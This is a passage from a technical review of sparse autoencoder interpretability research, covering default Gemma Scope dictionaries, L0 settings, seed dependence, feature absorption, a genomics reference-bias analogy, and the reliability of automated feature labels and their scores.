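On this account, old tools explain much of biologists' initial choice of genes, but not why they kept studying the same genes after the tools improved. Once a gene has a literature, new studies of it are easier to design and fund. The four papers from 2026 that used Gemma 2 may reflect a similar effect. Researchers who stay with Gemma 2 can compare their results with two years of earlier work, which is a good reason to use it even though a newer suite is free to download. However, interpretability has a much shorter history than genetics, and nobody has done an analysis like Stoeger's for language models, so it is too early to say how much of the concentration comes from the released dictionaries and how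 much from other attractions of the same models, such as their small size.

### Recommended settings and "canonical" entries

Gemma Scope 2 has many dictionaries for the same place in a model. For most purposes, Google DeepMind recommends residual stream SAEs with 262k latents and a medium L0, between 30 and 60. For circuit tracing it suggests transcoders with skip connections, perhaps with only 16k latents, because large graphs take so much compute. The page for the 4B model gives similar advice, with a width of 64k or 256k and a medium L0. But the sample code that McDougall and colleagues provide on that page loads a dictionary with 16k latents and a small L0, between 10 and 20, so someone who copies it gets neither the recommended width nor the recommended L0.

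The one Gemma 3 paper in the tally, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, also used 16k latents and an L0 of 10 to 20. The team had a better reason than copying code, because they wanted to analyse every layer and Google provides medium L0 dictionaries at only four layers of each model. Their main result held when they varied the width and the L0 on the 27B model. A default can therefore be unrepresentative without changing the finding, but the team knew this only because they tried other settings.

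Default dictionaries for Gemma 2 are often identified by a name that doesn't specify their L0. SAELens introduces its loading function with the example "layer_12/width_16k/canonical", which stands for one of several files with that layer and width but different L0 values. The introduction doesn't explain how that file was chosen. The examples that have surfaced are consistent with choosing the file whose L0 is nearest to 100. One user's "canonical" dictionary for layer 10 of the 2B model had an L0 of 77, and Neuronpedia's *GEMMA-2-9B · 9-GEMMASCOPE-RES-16K* page displays a file with an L0 of 100. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025), which looks for bias in models' internal representations, lists its Gemma dictionaries by their canonical names, widths and layers. Readers can use this list to load the same files as long as SAELens never changes what the names refer to.

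The name "canonical" can also mislead people about what they have loaded. In *Canonical SAEs missing matching explanations*, a question to SAELens's developers, SleepyLan took a canonical dictionary to be a reduced set of 2,304 latents and asked for matching labels. SleepyLan had probably read the wrong dimension of the decoder matrix, since 2,304 is the length of each activation vector in Gemma 2 2B. The name made the mistake easier because it suggests a special selection of latents, when it only marks which file to load. It also sounds more authoritative than it should. The 2025 comparison of widths found that a dictionary with 32k latents contained directions that had no close match in the 16k one and that improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction when added to it.

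### Is the usual L0 too low?

Researchers usually treat L0, the number of active latents, as a trade-off. A lower L0 gives a shorter description of each activation but a worse reconstruction, and people choose whichever balance suits them. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE trained below it learns the wrong directions.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so they started with toy models, artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves. Each feature is a direction $f_i$ at right angles to all the others, and each activation is a sum of the features that happen to be present:

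$$x = \sum_i m_i f_i$$

Here $m_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, or zero if the feature is absent. The true L0 is the average number of features present. An SAE trained on these data succeeds if each of its latents points along one feature.

The smallest toy model had five features, two of which were present on average. Feature $f_0$ tended to appear together with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features perfectly. When the L0 was set to 1.8, training moved the SAE away from the correct solution even though it had started there, and the latents for the other four features each picked up a component of $f_0$. When $f_0$ tended to be absent in the presence of the others, these latents picked up a negative component of it instead. In a real model, this could mean that a latent for French poetry contains a negative component of a Harry Potter feature, because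 the two subjects rarely occur together.

This happens because the SAE's loss rewards good reconstruction, and a mixed latent can reconstruct better than a correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove it first for two features of equal strength and an SAE that can use only one latent at a time. Suppose that $f_1$ appears alone in 40% of inputs, both features appear in another 40%, and the rest contain neither. If the first latent points exactly along $f_1$, it makes no error in the first case but misses $f_2$ completely in the second, so the average squared error is 0.4. Now suppose that the latent points along $\alpha f_1 + (1-\alpha) f_2$, scaled to length one. The average error becomes

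$$\frac{0.4\,(1-\alpha)^2 + 0.4\,(1-2\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$, the mixed latent's error is about 0.15, less than half that of the correct latent. It does slightly worse when $f_1$ appears alone, but much better when both features are present.

A second proof covers any number of features. If some inputs contain more features than the SAE can activate latents for, tilting the dictionary slightly away from the correct one lowers the error. Both proofs use a simplified SAE whose encoder and decoder share weights and have no offsets. The second also predicts mixing between features that occur together only by chance, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw no mixing when they trained an SAE on uncorrelated features. The theory therefore explains the pressure towards mixing but doesn't fully describe the SAEs that people train.

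In a larger toy model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 11 again found the right features. With an L0 of 18 it still learned many of them, but with an L0 of 5 every latent was affected. The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built a perfect dictionary by hand, limited it to the same number of active latents, and got an error of 4.88. Developers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and on such a plot the correct dictionary would have a higher error than the wrong one.

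Someone who downloads a dictionary with too low an L0 probably can't fix it with a little extra training. An SAE whose L0 started at 2 and was slowly raised to 11 during training kept many of its incorrect latents, while one whose L0 started at 20 and was lowered to 11 ended up with the right features.

For real models, the researchers needed a sign of mixing that didn't depend on knowing the features. They used the average similarity between the directions of every pair of latents:

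$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert$$

The SAE has $h$ latents, and $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$. If many latents contain part of the same feature, their directions become more similar and $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises. In the toy model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0.

They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, at a range of L0 values with three seeds each. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply when L0 fell below an elbow at about 200. At higher L0, Llama's curve had a clear lowest point, as in the toy model, while Gemma's stayed low over a wide range. They also measured sparse probing, which tests how well a simple classifier can detect a labelled property of a text from a few latents. On a benchmark of more than 100 such tasks, performance peaked near the same L0. This is important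 support because the tasks' labels don't rely on the researchers' theory about similar directions. The differences were modest, though. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the plotted probing scores lie between roughly 0.78 and 0.84, where 1 would be perfect.

Public dictionaries usually have a much lower L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most SAEs listed on both Neuronpedia and SAELens with a known L0 were below 100. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), an early large-scale labelling project, used Gemma dictionaries whose L0 was mostly between 30 and 60. People who train their own dictionaries may also end up with a low L0, since the sample configuration in SAELens sets the number of active latents to 100. If an L0 of 200 is about right, many researchers have been labelling and steering with mixed latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that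 this helps explain the disappointing results of steering with SAEs, but they didn't test that.

The paper acknowledges that its experiments cover only a few layers of two small models and two kinds of SAE, and that they assume features are linear directions, which may not be true of all features. Some of the $c_{\text{dec}}$ curves are almost flat over a wide range, so the measure is better at ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than at finding the best one. It also matches probing performance less well when L0 is high. The paper recommends using $c_{\text{dec}}$ together with other tests.

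The L0 of 200 doesn't transfer directly to Gemma Scope 2, which covers different models and uses a different training method. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on latents that are active too often, and they used a version of Matryoshka training, in which smaller groups of latents within the dictionary also have to reconstruct the activation on their own. Either change could reduce the mixing. But two results from the toy models suggest the concern still applies. First, JumpReLU SAEs tended to settle near the true L0 without being steered there, over a wide range of penalty strengths. Google's penalty probably prevents this because it pulls the L0 towards a preset value. Second, the best L0 was higher for wider dictionaries, at 11 with 50 latents and 7.6 with 25. By that reasoning, the 262k dictionaries Google recommends would need a higher L0 than the study's 32k ones, but Google's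 recommended range is 30 to 60.

Anyone could partly check this with the dictionaries that Google released at several L0 values, because $c_{\text{dec}}$ needs only the decoder weights. A large drop in $c_{\text{dec}}$ between an L0 of 50 and 150 would be a reason to doubt the medium setting. But these dictionaries couldn't reveal an elbow at 200 or above, so a full test would require new training runs.

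### The case for shared defaults

Without public suites, far fewer people could do this research. When Google DeepMind released the first Gemma Scope in 2024, it gave the high cost of training a full suite as the main obstacle to SAE research outside industry. Defaults save further time and compute. A student with one graphics card can load a canonical dictionary and start work the same day, while a sweep over widths and L0 values would take more time and compute than many small groups have.

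Shared defaults also make results easier to compare. If two papers use different models, layers and dictionaries, any of these differences could explain a disagreement between their results. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* could compare its new method with the same 16k dictionary that other groups had used, and run it through *SAEBench*'s existing tests. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* chose dictionaries of similar size across three models to make their results easier to compare.

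A good shared standard can expose the weaknesses of a default. *SAEBench* trained several kinds of SAE on the same two layers, one in Gemma-2-2B and one in Pythia-160M, at three widths and with L0 values from about 20 to 640. According to Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of eight metrics but slightly worse than others on the usual comparison of reconstruction and sparsity. Such a result is only possible when everything except the training method stays the same, and it agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's warning about judging SAEs by reconstruction.

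Several papers can agree because they share a flaw. If the latents in a popular dictionary mix correlated features, ten studies that use it may all report the same false connection, and the agreement will look like replication. A better default would help, but any single default has this problem. It is safer to start from the default, so that others can compare the result, and then repeat the main analysis with at least one dictionary that differs in L0 or width, and preferably on another model family. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* did all of this using only public dictionaries. For a small group, the repeat mostly requires more computing time, provided that someone has released a second dictionary for the same layer.

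## What does any single dictionary miss or distort?

A second dictionary is a useful check only if it could have given a different answer, and dictionaries of the same model differ a great deal. Width and L0 explain some of the differences, but two SAEs trained with the same settings on the same data also differ. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the loss stops falling. The loss has many low points, and the starting weights influence which one the SAE reaches.

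### How to compare two dictionaries

Since every dictionary numbers its latents differently, researchers compare directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, then finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i \cos\left(d_i,\ d'_{\pi(i)}\right)$$

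Here $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ in the first dictionary, and $d'_{\pi(i)}$ is the direction of its partner in the second.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran this algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. This threshold allows angles of up to about 45 degrees, but two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost always have a similarity close to 0.

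### Same data, different seed

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, a small open model, using the same eight billion tokens of the model's training text in the same order. Two such SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Each extra seed reduced this share by less than the one before, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

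Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret, although their labels scored lower on average. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well it predicted the latent's activity. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a label about characters embedded in longer words. A researcher who downloaded only that SAE might have found no latent for these citations.

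The overlap fell when the SAEs had more latents or when more latents were active on each token (a higher L0), and it rose with longer training. SAEs trained with the older L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Raising L0 to avoid mixed latents, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend, may therefore make the dictionary depend more on its seed.

Dictionaries in a public suite can look more consistent than they are when they share a starting point. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope suite had started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think an earlier study's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on that shared seed. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues started the instruction-tuned dictionaries from the base ones and the crosscoders from single-layer SAEs. A latent that appears in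 both members of such a pair may just have carried over from the first dictionary, so finding it in both isn't independent confirmation.

### Same model, different amount of data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) asked how much text an SAE needs. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule. For one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, 2.2% of latents matched the reference at 5 million tokens, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million.

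At 28.9%, about 4,700 of a dictionary's 16,384 latents would have a close match in the reference and about 11,700 would not, although both SAEs describe the same layer of the same model. Reconstruction was only modestly worse than in the reference at 5 million tokens and generally very close to it at 25 and 50 million, so a trainer who watched only the reconstruction error could have stopped long before the dictionary settled.

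More latents match under a weaker standard. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings already gave the same partner for 67% of latents. But this doesn't guarantee that the paired latents have similar meanings. In one pair from another type of SAE, with a similarity of around 0.5, one latent's label was about medical topics, particularly cancer, and its partner's was about mathematical expressions and code.

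Paulo and Belrose found only 42% overlap between two runs on identical data, so the 29% figure shouldn't be judged against 100%. The two dictionaries behind the 29% may also have been trained from the same seed, and different seeds might have lowered the overlap. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same random numbers.

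### Splitting, absorption and gaps

Even if everyone used the same seed and plenty of data, a dictionary could still misrepresent the model in at least four ways.

In feature splitting, several latents divide up what a person would consider one feature. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) looked for latents that track the first letter of a word and found two for the letter L in a 16k dictionary for layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 7112 responds to words that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 to words that start with a capital "L". Splitting is often harmless, and the finer division may be useful. But a researcher who finds only one of the two latents and switches it off will wrongly conclude that the model does not depend on the feature.

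Feature absorption is harder to notice. Latent 6510 in a dictionary for layer 3 seems to mean "starts with S" and activates on most such words. It does not activate on "short", even though the model encodes that word's first letter. Instead, latent 1085, which activates on "short" in its various spellings, supplies the "starts with S" information. The "starts with S" component of its direction is about a fifth as large as in latent 6510, but latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes roughly the same amount.

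Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by intervening on the model. Zeroing latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the right first letter far more than zeroing any other latent. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085, zeroing it had no significant effect.

The sparsity penalty explains why SAEs do this. Suppose that the activation for "short" is the sum of two features:

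$$x_{\text{short}} = d_S + d_{\text{short}}$$

A dictionary with a latent for each feature reconstructs this activation perfectly with two active latents. If the second latent instead points along $d_S + d_{\text{short}}$, it can reconstruct the activation perfectly by itself. The "starts with S" latent can then stay off, so the dictionary uses one fewer active latent and the loss falls by $\lambda$. The same change lowers the loss whenever one feature always implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". In a toy model with four features, the SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When one feature appeared only together with a broader one, the broader feature's latent stopped responding whenever both were present.

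Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the width or sparsity didn't remove it. The exceptions are also hard to predict. A reader couldn't tell from the top-activating examples for latent 6510 that "short" is missing.

Some features have no latent until the dictionary is wide enough. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported that a larger SAE had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. Someone who searched the smaller dictionary for one of these elements and found nothing could not conclude that Claude didn't know about it, because the dictionary was too small to include it.

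Finally, part of every activation is outside the dictionary altogether. A common measure of how much an SAE captures is explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Explained variance (EV) compares an SAE's reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$, and an EV of 1 means perfect reconstruction. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports an EV of 0.892 for its main SAEs on GPT-2. The latents therefore leave out about 11% of the variance, which anyone who looks only at latents will miss. Careful researchers, such as Chanin and colleagues, add the error back when they intervene so that the SAE's mistakes don't change the model's output, but this doesn't reveal what the missing part contains.

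Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, argues that splitting and absorption reveal more about the training objective than about the model. Dorrell analyses an idealised dictionary with an L1 penalty and proves that, at an optimum, no latent is active only when another latent is active. A latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, therefore can't coexist with one for digits in base64. An early SAE study did find that a base64 latent split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. This split doesn't show that the model lacks a general notion of base64, because the SAE would have split that notion even if the model had one.

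Dorrell also found that real SAEs satisfy the theory's conditions on their training data, but increasingly fail to as the data become less similar to it. A dictionary therefore partly describes the text it was trained on.

### Why SAEs don't find canonical units

Many early users of SAEs hoped that a large enough dictionary would list the features a model really uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Seed dependence is already evidence against uniqueness, and the paper's experiments address completeness and atomicity.

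To test completeness, the researchers used a method they call stitching, adding latents from a wider SAE to a narrower one, one at a time. They found directions missing from the 16k Gemma dictionary this way, and also applied the method to eight GPT-2 small SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents. Adding a latent usually lowered the reconstruction error if the narrower SAE had nothing similar, and usually raised it if it did, because the combined SAE then represented the same information twice. Each step up in width added both new latents and finer versions of existing ones.

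A second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", was trained on the decoder directions of the first to test whether the first SAE's latents were atomic. It expresses each latent's direction as a sum of a few simpler ones. For a latent representing Einstein, these included directions for scientists, Germany and famous people.

Composite latents like this can become more common as dictionaries grow. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow SAE can use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A wider one can use nine, one for each combination, so that only one is active. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution, although the first better describes what the model represents. On this view, a wider dictionary may combine features that a narrower one had kept apart, so it doesn't simply show the same features in finer detail.

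The evidence on atomicity is weaker than that on completeness, because a meta-SAE is an SAE with a sparsity penalty and will find some decomposition of almost anything. The Einstein result could mean that the model builds its representation of Einstein from simpler parts, or only that its direction for Einstein lies near those of related concepts. Either way, the paper's practical advice to try several widths and choose the one that suits the task still holds.

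### The case for an underlying structure

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the most direct reply. They assume that true "atomic" features exist and that every activation is a sum of a few of them. They then prove that an SAE of limited width, with a suitable L0 and a loss close to the best possible, will recover the most common ones. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs that contain atom $i$, and the atoms are numbered from most to least common, a dictionary of $m$ latents recovers atom $i$ whenever

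$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

The sum is the combined frequency of the atoms too rare to fit into the dictionary, and $C$ is a constant. As $m$ grows, the sum shrinks and rarer atoms pass the test. Wider dictionaries should therefore keep the common features of narrower ones and add rare ones.

Embedding models turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. In tests on two of them, about 70% of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. The overlap was at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that looks for the directions of greatest variation.

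The theory also predicts that a broad feature lost to splitting should return once the dictionary is wide enough. This happened in one case, where the best latent for texts beginning with "a" got worse as the width increased and then improved at the largest widths. The dip disappeared when the narrower SAEs could use more latents at a time, which suggests that setting L0 too low causes much of the splitting. Dorrell instead predicts that splitting continues without end in very wide dictionaries. The predictions may differ because Dorrell penalizes all activity, whereas the TopK SAEs that Peng and colleagues trained are not penalized for using as many latents as they are allowed.

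These results make it hard to argue that dictionaries are arbitrary. But nobody has shown that the results hold for the activations that Gemma Scope and similar suites describe, which come from text-generating models. Common features were also more likely to persist than rare ones, so the results are least reassuring for someone looking for rare behaviour. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that atoms exist.

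Gerasimov and colleagues offer a different defence. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the seed, and counted how often each latent reappeared. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Training on more text helped up to a point, but about 8% of the latents were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

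Removing the unstable latents damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity. The labels of unstable latents often described word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

Together, though, the unstable latents occupied a smaller part of the activation space than the stable ones, and it was much the same part in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the model has a group of related features within a low-dimensional subspace, and that many sets of directions describe that subspace about equally well. Similarly, any two directions in a plane can serve as its axes if they aren't parallel.

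They tested the idea on artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features in nearly every run. A latent for one of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs found similar subspaces. This shows that the mechanism can produce instability, but the paper notes that it doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

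Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, found similar agreement between different models. They paired latents that were active on the same tokens and measured how similarly the two sets were arranged in space, allowing for rotation. For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairing. However, they had first discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top word in common, and cases in which several latents shared a partner, which usually left about 20% of the pairs. The result is good evidence for a common core, but Lan and colleagues accept that a notable fraction of latents are specific to one SAE.

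The overlap figures look less contradictory side by side.

| Study | Difference between the dictionaries | Model | Latents with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed | Pythia-160M | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed | Llama 3 8B | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Seed | GPT-2 | 75% on average |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 50 million or 500 million tokens | Gemma-2-2B | 29% |
| Peng and colleagues | Training text | Two embedding models | 26% to 59% |
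| Peng and colleagues | Width, from 4K up to 131K | Two embedding models | About 70% |

Paulo and Belrose, like Ghosh's team, required both the encoder and decoder directions to match. The other two groups compared only the decoder directions, which makes a match easier to get. The studies' dictionaries also differ in width, and wider ones overlap less. Every study found partial agreement, so researchers mainly need to know whether a particular latent belongs to the stable part.

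Changes in training can reduce some of these problems. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bart Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reported that Matryoshka training reduces absorption, with slightly worse reconstruction. If one of the smaller groups of latents includes "starts with S" but not "short", that group still has to reconstruct the word "short", so the "starts with S" latent has to fire on that word. Absorption may therefore be less common in Gemma Scope 2 than in the first suite, which Chanin and colleagues tested. McDougall and colleagues still list whether the method resolves splitting as an open question.

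Gemma Scope 2 includes some dictionaries trained with extra random seeds, so researchers can check whether a latent reappears when the seed changes. Researchers have to train a second dictionary to run this check at a width and L0 that the extra seeds don't cover.

### Which claims survive

A claim that a direction has a certain effect doesn't depend on the dictionary being unique. Danilov and colleagues' results from steering with latent 3274 would be equally good evidence if the direction had come from a different SAE, or from no SAE, because they used the dictionary only to choose what to test. Likewise, a latent that predicts some property well on new text is a working detector however it was found.

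Claims about the dictionary as a whole don't hold up. Training with another seed would have produced a partly different set of labels, so the labels in one SAE are not a list of the model's concepts. Likewise, if an SAE has 40 latents for deception and 10 for honesty, the difference may reflect how the SAE split the two subjects.

A single dictionary is least reliable as evidence that a model doesn't represent a property. If a search finds no latent for the property, it may have been split, absorbed, captured only by a wider dictionary or lost in the reconstruction error. A latent's failure to activate on one passage is also poor evidence of absence, as the "short" example shows. A better test is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples of the property. In the first-letter experiments, probes did better than the best single latent in every SAE. But a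 failed probe doesn't prove absence, because the model could represent the property in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

Detection and control also need separate evidence. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) built a toy model with known features and looked for latents that pointed along them. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 features had a closely matching latent that never fired when the feature was present. In a degraded SAE, 17 did. Some of these latents still worked for steering. This can happen when a model stores two features in opposite directions, because one latent then lies along the same line as both but responds to only one. In GPT-2 small, only seven of 83 concepts had a closely matching latent, and one of those seven latents never fired for its concept. That sample is too small to show how common the problem is in real models.

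Claims about circuits are harder to classify because an attribution graph may correctly show that information about a subject passes from one layer to another, while its individual nodes depend on how one transcoder divided the subject up. If the latents involved are unstable, it is safer to make the claim about the subspace they span and test it by intervening on all of them together.

### Reference bias in genomics

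Geneticists have faced a similar problem with the human reference genome, most of which comes from a single donor. Sequencing machines commonly read DNA in fragments of around 150 bases, called reads. Software places each read where it fits the reference best and tolerates only a few differences. If a person's DNA differs a lot from the reference in some region, reads from there may fit nowhere, or fit better in the wrong place. Most analyses leave out the reads that the software can't place. The reference version of a gene then looks more common than it is, and sequences that the reference lacks disappear from the results.

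In *Mapping Bias Overestimates Reference Allele Frequencies at the HLA Genes in the 1000 Genomes Project Phase I Data* (2015), Débora Brandt and colleagues compared data from the 1000 Genomes Project, a large public survey, with results from a more reliable method. They studied the HLA genes, which help the immune system recognise infections and vary unusually widely between people. They report that 18.6% of the survey's calls at single variable positions in these genes were wrong, and that the errors tended to favour the reference genome.

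In *Assembly of a pan-genome from deep sequencing of 910 humans of African descent*, Rachel Sherman and colleagues (2019) pieced together the reads that other analyses ignore because they don't fit the reference genome. They found 296.5 million bases of sequence that the reference lacked, equal to about 10% of its length.

A pangenome replaces the single sequence with a collection of genomes, which software can store as a graph that branches wherever people differ. *A draft human pangenome reference* (Wen-Wei Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes the first draft, built from 47 people. The draft added 119 million bases and 1,115 gene duplications to the existing reference. Using it to analyse short reads reduced errors in finding small variants by 34% and detected 104% more large structural variants in each copy of the genome.

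A dictionary loses information in much the same way. If it has no latent for some property, the SAE approximates the activation with the latents it has and leaves the rest in the reconstruction error, the counterpart of Sherman's unplaced reads. Anyone can compute this error by subtracting $\hat{x}$ from $x$, and could train another SAE on it to see what the first one missed.

The closest thing to a pangenome so far is an experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues. They pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary of 16,384 latents from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents. However, they selected for what most runs had in common, while a pangenome is valuable largely because it keeps what a single reference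 leaves out. A shared collection for interpretability could also keep the rare latents and record how many runs found each one.

Such a collection would be harder to interpret than a pangenome. Every branch in Liao's graph is a stretch of DNA that somebody carries, so two different branches are two real variants. But two different latents may describe the same subspace in different ways, in which case counting both would overstate how many features the model has.

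## How accurate are feature labels, and what do their scores measure?

A latent can reappear in every training run and still have a misleading label. Many people find latents by searching the labels, so a bad label can lead them to the wrong latent or hide the right one. Label scores are supposed to catch such errors. Recent studies suggest that labels carry information about latents, but that a high score is weak evidence that a particular label is right.

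### How a label is made

OpenAI researchers introduced automatic labelling in 2023, when they had GPT-4 explain neurons in GPT-2 XL. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released open-source software for labelling SAE latents. Neuronpedia's server still runs a modified copy of it.

The software first runs the language model on a large collection of text, records where the latent is active, and picks some of those passages as examples. EleutherAI found that using only the passages where the latent is most active gave narrow labels that didn't fit its weaker activity. Labels scored better when the examples came from the whole range of activation. Some of that gain was unsurprising, because the test passages came from the whole range too.

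Next, the labelling model receives the passages with the active tokens marked and describes what they have in common. In one set of examples, the marked phrases were "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so a good label would mention idioms. The prompt can also include the strength of each activation, the words the latent promotes, or an instruction to reason step by step. None of these additions raised scores significantly in EleutherAI's tests, and step-by-step reasoning tended to make the labels vaguer.

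The words a latent promotes can still help to label it in individual cases. One latent in a Pythia model was active on assorted function words and punctuation marks, and the labelling model found no pattern in them. The words it promoted included "her", "she" and "herself", and with these the labelling model could write a label about female pronouns. A latent like this is better described by its effect on the output than by the text that activates it, but the usual tests only check whether a label predicts activation.

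### How a label gets its score

A second language model, the scorer, tests the label on further passages. In simulation, it predicts how active the latent is on every token, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. In detection, it reads whole passages and tries to pick out those that activate the latent. In fuzzing, it reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

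Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to produce a number for every token. Testing five passages took about 24,000 prompt tokens and 1,600 output tokens, compared with about 780 and 12 for detection or fuzzing. At July 2024 prices, scoring a million latents with GPT-4o mini cost about $4,700 by simulation and $125 by either of the other methods. Lower costs made it practical to label whole dictionaries. EleutherAI estimated that it could label 1.5 million GPT-2 latents for $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

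Detection and fuzzing, the cheaper tests, had known weaknesses from the start. The average of their scores had a correlation of only 0.61 with simulation scores. Looking at individual latents, the team found that the scorer was very bad at recognising wrongly marked passages in fuzzing, even though the software had chosen the wrong tokens at random.

A good label has to include the right passages and exclude the wrong ones. EleutherAI used the example of a latent that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, because it also covers passages where the latent is inactive. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow, because it misses "won't". Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to both kinds of error:

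$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{active passages accepted}}{\text{all active passages}} + \frac{\text{inactive passages rejected}}{\text{all inactive passages}}\right)$$

Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs for GPT-2 small each have 20 active passages and 5 inactive ones. If the scorer accepts 18 of the 20 and rejects 3 of the 5, it is right on 21 of 25, or 84%, but its balanced accuracy is (0.90 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.75. A scorer that accepted everything would be right 80% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing. Because there are only 5 inactive passages, a different answer on one of them changes the balanced accuracy by 0.1.

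### High scores without reading the label

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen tested whether a simple rule could do well on stored fuzzing runs without seeing the label or the text. The experiment used 500 random latents from a GPT-2 small dictionary and their 1,001 stored runs. Two language models, gemini-2.0-flash and llama-3.1-70b, had scored all but one of the runs.

The rule works because the software marks active and inactive passages differently. In an active passage, it marks the tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that passage. In an inactive passage, it marks randomly chosen tokens, and the number it marks is the average number of active tokens in the run's active passages, rounded up. This average includes active tokens below the 30% threshold. If every active passage has four active tokens, with activations of 10, 2, 1 and 1, each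 active passage gets one mark and each inactive passage gets four. In the GPT-2 runs, active passages had 1.9 marks on average and inactive ones had 3.6.

Chen's rule classifies a passage as inactive if it has exactly $n$ marks, and as active otherwise. Its average balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models given the labels. In one run, every inactive passage had two marks and every active passage had one, so the rule classified all 25 correctly.

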